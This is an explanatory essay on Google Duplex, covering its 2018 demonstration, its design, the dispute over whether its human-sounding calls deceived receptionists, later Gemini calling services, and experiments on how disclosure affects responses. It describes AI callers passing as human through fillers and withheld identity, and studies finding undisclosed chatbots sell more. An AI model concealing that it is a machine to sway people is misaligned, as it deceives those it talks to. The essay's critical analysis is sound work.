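# Google Duplex and the dispute over AI callers that pass as human

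## What Google showed in May 2018 and what it changed afterwards

Google Duplex is an automated system that telephones businesses on a user's behalf to book a table or a haircut or to ask about opening hours. Its voice is synthetic, but many people who hear it take it for a person's. Google announced Duplex on 8 May 2018 at I/O, its annual developer conference, as an addition to Google Assistant, the voice-operated helper on its phones and speakers. Within a day, critics accused the company of building a machine that would pass as human because nobody had told people otherwise. Google responded by promising that the system would identify itself. Legislators have since written rules on whether a machine that talks like a person must say that it is a machine.

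### The two recordings

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played recordings of two phone calls to a crowd he put at over 7,000. He did not run the system live. According to The Singju Post's transcript of the keynote, he first made a commercial case for it by saying that 60% of small businesses in the United States had no online booking system. A user could tell the Assistant to arrange a haircut for Tuesday between 10 and noon, and the Assistant would phone the salon in the background and send a confirmation afterwards.

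In the salon recording, a woman answered and a female-sounding voice asked for an appointment for "a client". The voice later asked whether anything was available between 10 a.m. "and, uh, 12 p.m." Greenemeier noted in *Google's AI Assistant Does Your Talk Tasks* that it briefly sounded like a machine there, because it pronounced the two times in mismatched tones, like a bank's hold message reading out the minutes left to wait.

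The restaurant call went less smoothly, which is why Pichai chose to play it. A male-sounding voice asked for a table for four, and the woman who answered said that the restaurant took no reservations for fewer than five people. Skift's *Google Sees Robotic Restaurant Reservations in Our Future* (2018) recounted that the caller responded with follow-up questions, including how long the wait for a table usually was. The woman did not seem to be listening closely, and by Greenemeier's count the caller had to tell her three times that the day was Wednesday.

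Both voices used fillers such as "um", "uh" and "mm-hmm", which engineers call speech disfluencies. Neither voice said it was a machine or that the call was being recorded. After each clip, Pichai told the audience that the call was real. Axios' *Google's AI is the talk of its big I/O conference* (2018) described the reaction as "a mix of awe and concern".

Google chose the two clips, so they could not show how often such calls worked. Pichai said only that the company had many more like them.

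### How Duplex works

On the day of the keynote, Leviathan and Matias (2018), two of the engineers behind the system, explained how it works in *Google Duplex*, a post on Google's research blog. Throughout a call, the system repeatedly converts the sound from the line into text with speech recognition software and passes the text to a recurrent neural network. This is a program that engineers tune on examples instead of writing out its rules, and it processes a sequence piece by piece while retaining some information from earlier pieces. The network also receives features of the audio, the conversation history, and details of the errand, such as the service wanted and the time of day. The system uses these inputs to produce the text of a reply, which speech synthesis software reads aloud.

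The conversation history matters because many phrases used on the phone are ambiguous on their own. "Ok for 4" can accept a time or a party size, and the sentence that shows which one is meant may have come several turns earlier. Speech recognition errors make this worse, since people speak faster and less clearly on the phone than they do to a machine, often with background noise.

Google trained the network on anonymized phone conversations, and trained the part that interprets speech separately for each task. Leviathan and Matias presented limiting Duplex to "closed domains" as one of the project's main insights. These are kinds of conversation narrow enough for engineers to explore nearly everything that might come up. In 2018, Duplex could hold conversations only about restaurant reservations, hair appointments and holiday opening hours.

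Duplex produced its voice with two speech engines. A concatenative engine joined short pieces of recorded speech, and a second engine generated new sound using Google's neural speech models Tacotron and WaveNet. Using both let the engineers control intonation.

Duplex also had to reply at the speed the listener expected. Someone who says "hello?" expects an immediate answer, so at such moments Duplex switched to faster but less reliable models, including those that judge whether the other person has finished speaking. In extreme cases it used a rough approximation instead of waiting for the neural network, usually with a more hesitant reply. This brought the response time under 100 milliseconds. After a complicated sentence, the engineers sometimes added a delay because an instant answer sounded unnatural.

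When Duplex detected a task it could not finish, such as an unusually complex appointment, it handed the task to a human operator. Operators also supervised its calls while it learned a new domain, correcting it in real time until it performed well enough not to need supervision.

Leviathan and Matias gave two reasons for the fillers. First, the system inserted an "um" where it paused or joined widely differing pieces of sound, so that the listener would understand that it was still processing. Second, conversations with fillers sounded more familiar and natural in Google's user studies.

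Scott Huffman, the vice president of engineering for Google Assistant, added a practical argument in June. He played reporters an early prototype, a computerized British male voice that filled an awkward silence with a misplaced "Hello". People hung up on it. He said the success rate rose with every step as the team made the voice more natural (Nakashima, 2018, *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*). This is believable but weak evidence about fillers in particular, because the team was improving the whole voice at the time. Gruber (2018), a technology blogger, asked why, if the imperfections are so useful, Google Assistant does not also say "um" to its own user, who knows it is a machine. He concluded that the fillers did serve to make the person on the line think the caller was human, though he was not sure this was wrong.

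### From a vague promise to "disclosure built-in"

In their post, the engineers Leviathan and Matias called transparency "a key part" of a good experience. They wrote that Google wanted to be clear about "the intent of the call" and would experiment with the right approach over the coming months. But a receptionist could know that a caller wanted a haircut at ten without knowing that the caller was software. Matias went a little further with the news site CNET, saying that Duplex would likely tell people they were talking to a virtual assistant.

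Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist then at the University of North Carolina who studies the social effects of technology, wrote the criticism that most reports quoted. On Twitter she called the demonstration "horrifying". South Carolina Public Radio's *Google's New Voice Bot Sounds, Um, Maybe Too Real* (2018) reproduces her complaint that the Assistant had pretended to be human without disclosing that it was a bot, that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line, and that the room had cheered. In a second message she called it deliberate deception and asked for reliable signals that distinguish humans from machines. The entrepreneur Anil Dash objected that Duplex violated informed consent by design.

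On the evening of 10 May, a Google spokesperson replied, "We are designing this feature with disclosure built-in," promised that the system would be "appropriately identified", and described what the company had shown at I/O as an early technology demo. *Google now says controversial AI voice calling system will identify itself* (Statt) took this to mean some kind of spoken announcement, and noted that nobody had said on stage that disclosure would be mandatory. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) welcomed the reply but called it belated. Google executives disputed that. According to Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded*, which cites people who knew of the discussion, they assured employees at a staff meeting later in May that the Duplex team had been thinking about disclosure long before the announcement.

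The pledge was firmer than the blog post, but it did not specify the wording of the disclosure, when in the call it would come, or what would happen when a human operator was on the line.

Some reporters doubted Pichai's account of the recordings. Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) reported on 17 May that Axios staff had called more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one answered with the name of the business. The people in Google's clips said only "Hello, how can I help you?" and "Hi, may I help you?" The clips also had no audible background noise, and neither business asked for a phone number. Google declined to name the businesses, even under a written guarantee of confidentiality, and did not answer when Axios asked whether it had edited the audio.

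Google probably edited some recordings to protect the identity of the businesses, as a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, although a company spokesman would not comment. Reporters traced the restaurant to Hongs Gourmet in Saratoga, California. An employee there confirmed the call and said that Google had given no warning of it, according to PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?*. The restaurant call, at least, therefore seems to have been real, with its greeting trimmed, and the woman who took it had not been told that the caller might be a machine. Huffman later conceded to CNN, in a remark that Gruber quoted, that the presentation had perhaps made Duplex look "a little too polished".

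### What the caller said first

In late June 2018 Google let journalists answer Duplex calls at a hummus restaurant in Mountain View and a Thai restaurant in New York. The voice began, "Hi, I'm calling to make a reservation." The next sentence was new: "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." This was upfront disclosure, meaning the machine identified itself without being asked, though only after making its request.

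Duplex also now told people who asked "Are you a robot?" that it was an automated system built by Google, according to the Daily Herald's *Why Google's new AI assistant tells you it's a robot*. In the article, Huffman and his colleague Nick Fox said they chose upfront disclosure after experts argued that people should be able to consent before talking to a bot. They had considered a robotic voice but preferred one that sounded human and identified itself as automated.

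Duplex did not always respond when someone questioned its opening. When the newspaper's reporter answered with "What's that?", the software missed the question over the background noise and carried on with its reservation. When an Associated Press reporter objected to the recording, Duplex offered a call on an unrecorded line, and a human phoned back within minutes to finish the booking.

In a promotional video that Google released the same month, the Assistant used a different script: "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant calling to make a reservation for a client." It then said that this was an "automated call" and that it was being recorded. Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* reports that in the tests that summer, the recording notice played only in states that legally required it.

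In November Google opened Duplex to a small group of Pixel phone owners in four American cities. VentureBeat filmed one of the first bookings, at Cafe Prague in San Francisco. The caller said, "Hi, I'm calling to make a reservation for a client," and then, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded." The caller no longer used the word "automated", and Google appeared to have quietly gone back on its pledge after six months. The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) compared the new wording with that of the June video and found it inadequate.

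Google then explained that the caller had been a person. In this early phase, some calls were automated and human operators made others to provide a baseline for comparison. According to BGR's *Google Duplex Phone Calls Aren't Doing A Good Job*, a spokesman said that automated calls would announce themselves as automated, while human callers would mention only the recording.

| Occasion | How the caller identified itself | Who was speaking | Did the words reveal a machine? |
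|---|---|---|---|
| I/O recordings, May 2018 | In the salon call, as calling for "a client" | Machine | No |
| Press demonstrations, June 2018 | "Google's automated booking service" | Machine | Yes |
| Promotional video, June 2018 | "the Google Assistant", on an "automated call" | Machine | Yes |
| VentureBeat's booking, November 2018 | "calling from Google" | Human | No, and there was none to reveal |

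On this evidence Google had kept its word. But before the correction, several experienced listeners had studied the recording and mistaken the human caller for a machine. *Video Shows Google Duplex Making a Real Restaurant Reservation*, an analysis on the trade site Voicebot, went through the transcript line by line and praised the software for saying "It's for two people" instead of just "two", and for its friendly "Bye-bye". VentureBeat's columnist thought the pauses were a little too long. Under Google's arrangement, whoever answered the phone had to know that a caller from Google who does not say "automated" is a person, and nobody had told restaurants that.

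Lauren Goode of Wired had already mistaken a human for a machine during a test call in June. In her account, which Gruber quoted, she derailed the call by asking about allergies and high chairs, and another voice came on and completed the booking. She learned afterwards that the second voice was a human operator.

### How many of the callers were human

Google said in June 2018 that Duplex completed about four out of five calls without human help. In May 2019, The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) tested the service, by then available on many more phones, and gave a fuller account. Google told the newspaper that about 25% of Duplex calls started with a human caller, and that a human intervened in about 15% of the calls started by a machine.

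Machines began 75% of the calls and finished 85% of those alone, so they handled about 64% of all calls from beginning to end (0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375). A person did some or all of the talking in the rest, more than a third of Duplex calls. The machine had probably not become worse since the previous summer, since 85% is slightly better than the earlier figure of four in five. The overall share was lower because people began the other 25% of calls. Google said it used people when it was unsure whether a business took reservations, or when the user might be a spammer.

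People made three of the newspaper's four successful bookings, a larger share than Google's figures imply. If 64% of bookings were automated and the calls were independent, at most one of four would be automated about one time in seven, so the result does not contradict those figures. The sample is also too small to confirm them.

The one automated caller introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and said "um". When the restaurant's manager, Jin Park, asked whether there would be children, it replied that it was booking for a client and was not sure. Park said afterwards that it was like a real person talking. At another restaurant, a waiter asked a caller with an Irish accent whether he was a robot. The caller, who was human, laughed and said no.

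In a post during the pandemic, *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, Google reported that 99% of Duplex calls were entirely automated, much higher than the earlier 64%, and that it always disclosed the automated system when making a call. The improvement may well be large, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. By then Duplex was also phoning businesses in bulk to check their opening hours and takeout service for Google's own listings. These calls had led to over 3 million updates since the start of the pandemic, compared with a little more than a million bookings since launch. Asking a shop when it closes is easier than negotiating a table, so a larger share of easy calls would raise the automated share even if Duplex had not improved.

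### Google's calls in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Google launched a wider calling service in its search engine, using an AI system to phone local businesses and ask about prices and available appointments. Robby Stein, a vice president for Google Search, told The Verge that the system would "announce itself as an AI from Google" acting for a customer (*Google's AI can now make phone calls for you*). That November Google added calls to shops to check whether a product is in stock. In *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, Srinivasan (2025) described this feature as Duplex technology upgraded with Gemini, Google's family of large AI models.

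At the end of 2025, calls from Google's AI to ask about prices still made up less than 1% of calls to eligible businesses, according to Invoca (2025), which sells software for tracking business calls. Invoca also found that the number of these calls had roughly quadrupled between October and November.

Google has since moved Duplex into the Gemini app. Owners of its Pixel 11 phone could test calls from the app in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026), and on 20 November Google published an engineering account of the new version. Gemini 4 models have replaced the separate models for each kind of call. *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026) explained that these models handle the understanding, planning and talking, and that users describe an errand in their own words. The system is therefore largely free of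 the narrow domains that made the 2018 version possible, but the caller still says upfront that it is automated. It can accept a later table only if the user's instructions allow that, and it cannot pay a deposit over the phone, according to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026).

The best guide to the wording of the disclosure is a Google help page for business owners, *Help protect against fraudulent calls*, which gives two sample openings. In one, the caller greets the business on behalf of Google Maps, explains that it is calling to update the opening hours, and then says "I'm an automated service". In the other, the caller says that Google is helping people find restaurants, and then "This is an automated service from Google". Both samples date from the pandemic and concern Google's own listings, not a customer's booking. In each, the disclosure comes after the greeting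 and the purpose but before the first question, much as it did at the hummus restaurant in 2018.

People are still involved in some calls. According to the same page, some come from "a manual operator", and another Google help page describes the calls that check business details as automated but monitored by a live supervisor. Google also monitors and records the calls it makes on behalf of customers, which reach businesses throughout the United States except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. A business can opt out of these calls by changing a setting in its Google profile or telling the caller to stop.

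## Were the calls deceptive?

Tufekci called the salon call deliberate deception, while Google's engineers said they had wanted a natural voice. Both claims can be true, because a machine can sound human without being mistaken for a person, and that mistake can happen without deception.

Whether a machine sounds human depends only on its voice. Software that reads an audiobook may sound exactly like an actor, but a listener who has seen the label knows it is software. A machine passes as human when someone takes it for a person because nobody has told them otherwise, whether or not anyone planned this. Deception also requires someone to deliberately cause or sustain the false belief.

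### Lying, misleading and keeping silent

Philosophers define lying more narrowly than deception. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement, so an unmarried person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring, and people can also deceive by faking an accent or saying nothing. But deception must succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Many philosophers use "mislead" more broadly, to include causing a false belief by accident.

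The most common objection to this definition of deception is that it requires creating a new false belief, when someone can also deceive by maintaining one the other person already has. This matters for Duplex because a receptionist answering the phone probably assumes the caller is human before hearing a word.

*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes the philosopher's list of three ways to deceive without lying: making true but misleading statements, acting to convey a false impression, and deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. The salon call could have been deceptive in any of these ways.

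The caller's words contain no obvious lie in the version printed in Scientific American's *Google's Duplex AI Scares Some People*. The call began, "Hi. I'm calling to book a woman's haircut for a client," which was true if someone wanted the haircut. But "client" suggests a human assistant with an employer. If Google chose the word for that reason, the sentence was what philosophers call a palter, a truthful statement meant to imply something false.

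The caller's manner is a stronger candidate for deception. Duplex said "um" before giving the date and "mm-hmm" when the receptionist asked it to wait a second. An interjection cannot be a lie because it makes no statement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists interjections among the ways to deceive.

The caller also never said that it was software. Withholding information is not always deceptive, and *Lying, deception, and related concepts* treats it separately from lying and deception. A caller who does not mention her age, for example, deceives nobody. Silence becomes deceptive when someone keeps quiet so that the listener will form or keep a false belief. Fallis argues in *Lying and omissions* that such omissions can be as misleading and as dangerous as outright lies. In the salon call, the silence concealed that the caller was software only because its manner was humanlike,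 since the receptionist would have recognized a flat, mechanical voice.

The traditional definition of deception is awkward to apply to Duplex, which may have had no beliefs or intentions. Danaher's definition in *Robot Betrayal* fits better. Under it, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates people's expectations of such signals, and doing so serves an ulterior end, either its own or someone else's. Danaher was writing about robots with bodies, but the definition also works for a voice on the phone, and it makes Google's intention the relevant one.

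### What the receptionist believed

The critics' case against the salon call has four premises:

1. The receptionist believed that she was talking to a person.
2. Google intended her to believe this, or foresaw that she would.
3. She had an interest in knowing the truth.
4. Nothing outweighed that interest.

The recording is the only direct evidence of what the woman at the salon believed. The BBC's *Would you hang up on Google's AI?* pointed out that nobody outside Google knew whether the company had prepared the people who answered. Google declined to name the salon, so reporters could not ask her. She sounded like someone talking to a customer, but she might have spoken the same way to a caller she knew was a machine.

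Even so, the receptionist very probably took the caller for a person. In May 2018 hardly anyone had heard of software that could phone a salon and negotiate a time, so she had no reason to consider the possibility. People still make this mistake, even though they now have far more reason to be suspicious. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had phoned her about property, was not a person. The receptionist may never have consciously thought "this is a human being", since people rarely think that about callers, but an assumption she took for granted is still a belief that someone else can sustain.

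### What Google intended

Tufekci inferred Google's intention from the fillers, while Thomas King, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute's Digital Ethics Lab, inferred it from the design of Google's test. He told TechCrunch that the experiments appeared "to have been designed to deceive", because they mainly tested whether people could tell the voice from a real person's. The Loop's *Duplex shows Google failing at ethical and creative AI design* (2018) reproduced his remarks.

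Shane Mac, who ran a company that made automated assistants, had a less sinister explanation for Duplex's natural sound. In an interview carried by WOSU (2018), he said it was probably "technology for technology's sake".

The best objection to Tufekci's inference is that an "um" also lets the listener know the system is still processing, which is useful on the phone, where silence can mean a dropped line. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues wrote in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019) that a machine would not ordinarily hesitate like this except to trick people. That seems too strong. But Google chose the sounds that people make, even though "one moment, please" would also have told the receptionist to wait and "okay" could have replaced "mm-hmm".

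Google must have foreseen that the receptionist would take the caller for a person. One test of whether it also intended her to believe this is whether its plan would have failed if she had known the truth. The booking could still have succeeded, since a month later Duplex was announcing itself and still making reservations. But the demonstration would have lost most of its effect, because the audience was cheering a machine that a receptionist could not tell from a person. Google therefore probably did intend the false belief in the calls it played on stage.

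Google's staff described their aims differently. The day after the keynote, Huffman rejected giving Duplex an obviously robotic voice. "People will probably hang up," he told Bloomberg News (*Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment*, 2018). The same day Ryan Germick, a designer who worked on the Assistant, told developers, "We don't want to pretend to be a human." Bloomberg News presented this as an apparent disagreement, though the two men were talking about different things. Germick was discussing the Assistant in general, whose users know what it is, and he agreed that Google wanted it to be human enough to keep them engaged. Huffman was discussing strangers who answer the phone, and he suggested that the caller could introduce itself as the Google Assistant. A natural-sounding caller that identified itself would have satisfied both of them. The recordings had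 the kind of voice Huffman wanted, but they are hard to reconcile with Germick's principle.

### What she lost by not knowing

The salon got a ten o'clock booking, the same one it would have got from a person. One Google employee compared Duplex to OpenTable, a website that automates restaurant reservations without raising fears that it will learn to dupe people at other tasks. Restaurant workers told The Spoon, a food technology news site, that they would not mind a call from an AI as long as it took no longer than one from a human.

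The workers' answer is good evidence that many people in the receptionist's position would not feel wronged. But their answer depended on the machines not wasting their time, which a worker can judge only if she knows which callers are machines. Duplex also differs from OpenTable's web form, which nobody mistakes for a customer.

People also have practical reasons for wanting to know whether a caller is a machine. Bloomberg News reported that Duplex might end the call if someone strayed from its few subjects. A receptionist who knew she was talking to Duplex could keep her questions simple. She might also decide to be less patient, as the BBC's reporter expected to be with customers who "couldn't be bothered" to phone. And people chatting to another person don't usually expect the conversation to be played to thousands of software developers, as this one was. A recording notice would have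 partly addressed this.

These interests are real but modest. In *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, said he hoped society would default to a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. The salon call would fall under the broader right, but probably not the narrower one.

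Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, was less concerned with this receptionist. She said Google had an obvious obligation to disclose, because machines that freely pose as people would be useful for scams and hoaxes. Her example was a panicked caller who reports a shooting nearby, answers a few questions convincingly, and hangs up. She wanted legislation because she thought that even if Google behaved well, some less conspicuous company would take advantage of the technology. She also gave Google credit for showing the public what was now possible.

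The Scientific American columnist who welcomed Duplex thought such fears were overblown. Google had to code the system separately for each kind of call, so it could not phone a dentist, "let alone voters or potential customers". He expected receptionists to get used to it, as people had got used to Siri and automated phone menus. His description of Duplex was fair in 2018 but a poor guide to what followed. Bryson's prediction has held up better, since Google's caller no longer has those limits and "Daniel" was phoning potential customers.

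### Hang-ups and users who cannot phone

Google's defenders could accept all of this and still argue that the benefits outweighed the receptionist's interest. If people hang up on a robotic voice, the user gets no appointment and the salon loses a customer. Rishi Chandra, a Google vice president, told Scientific American's columnist that only a few people could afford a personal assistant and that Google wanted to make one "accessible to everyone". The service could also help people who may be unable to phone a salon at all, such as those who are deaf or do not speak the local language.

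This is a good argument for letting machines make calls, and a fairly good one for giving them pleasant voices. It is a much weaker argument for not telling people that the caller is a machine. Duplex could have kept its voice and added a sentence to disclose this, as Huffman himself proposed. In Tom's Guide's *Leading Ethicist Says Google Duplex Will Make Us Less Human*, David Ryan Polgar, a technology ethicist who liked the idea of automating routine calls, said it was fine "as long as both sides are knowledgeable about it".

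The argument for not disclosing that a caller is automated is stronger if disclosure makes people hang up. But then the benefit comes from keeping the receptionist from a choice she would have made had she known the truth, which is close to what the critics were complaining about. A deaf customer whom every salon hangs up on also has a serious grievance, but deceiving the receptionist is not obviously the remedy, since the salon's owner could tell staff to take automated calls.

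Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, whose experiment found that people cooperated less with partners they believed to be bots, argued that the people who deal with machines must decide whether machines may hide their nature. Otherwise, hiding it would violate those people's autonomy and dignity. But a machine cannot ask a receptionist for this permission during a call, because asking reveals that it is a machine and "there is no un-knowing that fact". People would have to agree on a policy in advance and accept that machines would sometimes deceive them without asking.

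Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared such a policy to blind auditions, in which an orchestra's jury agrees to hear musicians from behind a screen. But they noted that blind auditions make hiring fairer as well as better, whereas nobody owes fairness to a bot, and hiding the bot may conflict with respect for the person it talks to. The salon receptionist, unlike the jurors, also had no idea that anything was hidden. The comparison would be closer if salon staff knew that some callers would be machines that did not identify themselves, though staff might then begin to doubt every caller. Talal Rahwan, who led the study, declined to take a position on the ethics, but told el-Showk that a blanket policy "may not always be optimal for all objectives".

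### Four hard cases

If a voice full of fillers announces at the start that it is automated, it sounds human but should not pass as human, and its "um" deceives nobody about what is calling. Bill Noble, who called the fillers in Google's recordings "an especially harsh betrayal", wrote that he would not mind them from a voice he knew was a computer. If a waiter misses the announcement over the noise of the kitchen, the machine passes as human by accident, which is misleading in the philosophers' wide sense but not deceptive. The call would be deceptive if the company learned that waiters often missed the announcement and left it inaudible because more of them then stayed on the line.

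Most listeners will immediately recognise a flat, mechanical voice as a machine, so they don't need to be told that it is one. Without being told, a few may take it for a bored employee reading from a script, but that is an accident unless the company is counting on it.

The words "calling from Google" are true whether a person or a machine says them. When a machine says them in a human voice, they could be a palter, because the listener learns that Google is calling but can still assume the caller is an employee. In the November 2018 booking, the caller was a person, so the restaurant would have been right to assume so, and the journalists who took the caller for a machine were misled. Google does not seem to have planned that confusion, but made it likely by using both people and machines for the same service under the same name.

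The call-centre worker with the Irish accent told the waiter the truth when he said he was not a robot. If Duplex had given the same answer, it would have been Google's first outright lie in these calls, because Duplex would have been answering a direct question about what it was. An evasive answer would be harder to classify. When the AI researcher Toby Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri in 2015 whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its "existential status". Someone holding an iPhone knows that this joke comes from a machine, but a waiter who heard it from an unknown caller might reasonably think a human was joking. Disclosure on request therefore works only if the waiter thinks to ask and the caller answers plainly.

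### Wider arguments for disclosure

Walsh included his exchange with Siri in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), which argued for a law with two requirements. Designers should make an autonomous system "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides" an autonomous system, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. He took the name from Alan Turing, who proposed a test of whether a machine can pass as human, and from a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh admitted that the old law was too restrictive and that the railways had profited from it, but he thought the public had a right to a warning while it adjusted to a new technology. He accepted that society might later repeal his law too.

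The Duplex that journalists tested in June 2018 would have roughly met only one of Walsh's requirements. It identified itself, but only after making its request, and people could easily mistake its voice for a person's. Walsh's comparison with toy guns suggests a reason to keep the design requirement even when a machine announces itself. California required toy guns displayed in public to be clear or brightly coloured so that a police officer could recognise one at any moment. A distinctive voice would likewise help a listener who missed the announcement. This is a reasonable argument for some audible marker, such as a tone, but a weaker one for an unpleasant voice that makes people hang up. Walsh allowed that passing as human might be useful in interactive fiction or, more controversially, in companions for the elderly.

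Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger's *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) classifies forms of "dishonest anthropomorphism", the use of human-like features to mislead people about a machine, and the harms it can cause. *Block that metaphor* (2018), an account of an early draft, explains that they wanted designers to use the classification when building privacy protections into household robots. A standard example in this literature is a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. People react automatically to eyes and voices, so they expect a machine that has them to have human limits too. The salon call fits this pattern because the human-sounding caller gave no sign that Google was keeping a recording.

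Danaher objects that Leong and Selinger fail to distinguish between a robot signalling a capacity or inner state that it lacks and a robot concealing one that it has. He regards concealment as the serious wrong, a kind of betrayal. He thinks signalling an absent state is usually not deception, because people can judge anyone's inner states only by behaviour, and a machine that consistently behaves as if it had a feeling gives the same evidence as a person would. If he is right, Duplex's "um" was not dishonest merely because a machine produced it. But this does not show that the salon call was honest, because the receptionist's likely mistake was about whether the caller was human, a plain fact that Google knew and she did not. On Danaher's view, the unannounced recording would also count as concealment if the human voice helped to hide it.

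The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the most sweeping argument in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay for The Atlantic. He thought machines that pass as human would damage trust between people, even if everyone learned to detect them, just as forged notes damage trust in all notes. He also thought they could manipulate voters on a scale that would threaten democracy. He wanted to outlaw making them or passing them along, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who removed the watermarks that would identify them. Phones and computers would check for the watermark and interrupt a fake message with a warning, much as a hidden pattern on banknotes protects most currencies.

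Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist. Some readers of *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, thought the essay conflicted with Dennett's own philosophy. He had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does, so they questioned his grounds for calling a sufficiently capable machine counterfeit. Other readers had a good reply: a machine might really have beliefs and still not be a person, and Dennett objected only to its posing as one.

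Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money is less convincing for a single phone call. Someone who accepts a forged note loses its value, whereas the salon probably gained a customer. His argument holds for the practice as a whole, since each undisclosed call gives people slightly more reason to doubt later callers, including human ones. It gives no reason to object to Duplex if the system says it is an AI. His technical remedy would have been little help to a salon with an ordinary landline, because the phone has no software to check for a watermark, so the caller would still have to disclose what it was.

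## What disclosure does to a conversation

An AI caller that identifies itself at the start of a call informs everyone who hears the opening words, but some of them may hang up. Fewer people hang up when the caller discloses only on request, but that is because most of them are never told they are talking to an AI.

### An automated dispatcher calls truck drivers

The experiment closest to Duplex took place on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to receive calls from an automated dispatcher. The dispatcher asked about a route, described a load and asked whether the driver could take it. A person would discuss the price later.

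Xu and colleagues tested six versions of the caller and published sample calls in their *Online Appendix*. In the basic version, the caller introduced itself as "the dispatcher from Yunyou Logistics", which sounds like a person's job. A second version began, in the published translation, "I am an AI customer service from YunYou Logistics." The other four added humanlike sounds of two kinds, interjections such as "eh", "mm-hmm" and "super" and filler words such as "that, uh" and "so, um". The Duplex recordings also contained both kinds.

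About 85% of drivers responded to the basic version, and about 35% showed interest in the load. The table gives the change from those rates in percentage points.

| Version of the caller | Response rate | Interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed that it was an AI | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Used interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Used filler words | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Used both | +7.3 | +13.3 |
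| Used both and disclosed | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure alone cut the response rate to about 74% and made drivers more likely to hang up, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*. This supports Google's defenders, who feared hang-ups. But disclosure had no measurable effect on how many drivers showed interest (the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.0). Among drivers who responded, interest was higher after disclosure, so most of those who hung up would probably have turned the load down anyway.

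When the caller disclosed that it was an AI, adding humanlike sounds raised the response rate by about 13 points and interest by about 14 (last row of the table). This matters for the argument over Duplex's "um" because the sounds seem to help even when the caller isn't hiding that it is an AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that the sounds increase trust, since drivers also gave more information to callers that used filler words. However, the caller still referred to itself as "the dispatcher" after disclosing, so a driver who missed the first sentence could have taken it for a person.

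Even when the voice was humanlike, disclosure lowered the response rate by 5.5 points. According to the business school's article, the benefit of humanlike speech appeared similar with or without disclosure. That is true of interest in the load but not of the response rate.

YunYou has since adopted the humanlike sounds. Among 572 drivers who received calls both before and after the change, the response rate rose by 6.8 points and interest by 12.4. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

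### Sales calls and a game of trust

An earlier field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, found that disclosure had a far larger negative effect. It studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. The callers were proficient workers, inexperienced workers or a chatbot. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot at the beginning of the conversation, after the conversation, after a purchase, or not at all.

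The chatbot that never disclosed that it was a machine sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7% in relative terms, so if ten customers in a hundred would buy from the undisclosed chatbot, only about two would buy from the disclosed one. By the same measure, the truck drivers' response rate fell by about 13%.

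Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and ended calls sooner. They thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same software had matched the best salespeople when customers weren't told what it was. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later reduced the loss in sales. But disclosure after the conversation protects sales largely by letting the machine pass as human during the call. The loss was also smaller among customers with previous experience of AI, which suggests that it might shrink as more people gain that experience.

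Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separated the effect of playing with a bot from the effect of being told that one's partner is a bot. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, but two players who cooperate do better than two who betray each other. Half the players had a human partner and half had a bot. Within each half, some were told the truth about their partner and others were told the opposite, which produced four groups of 160 to 188 people.

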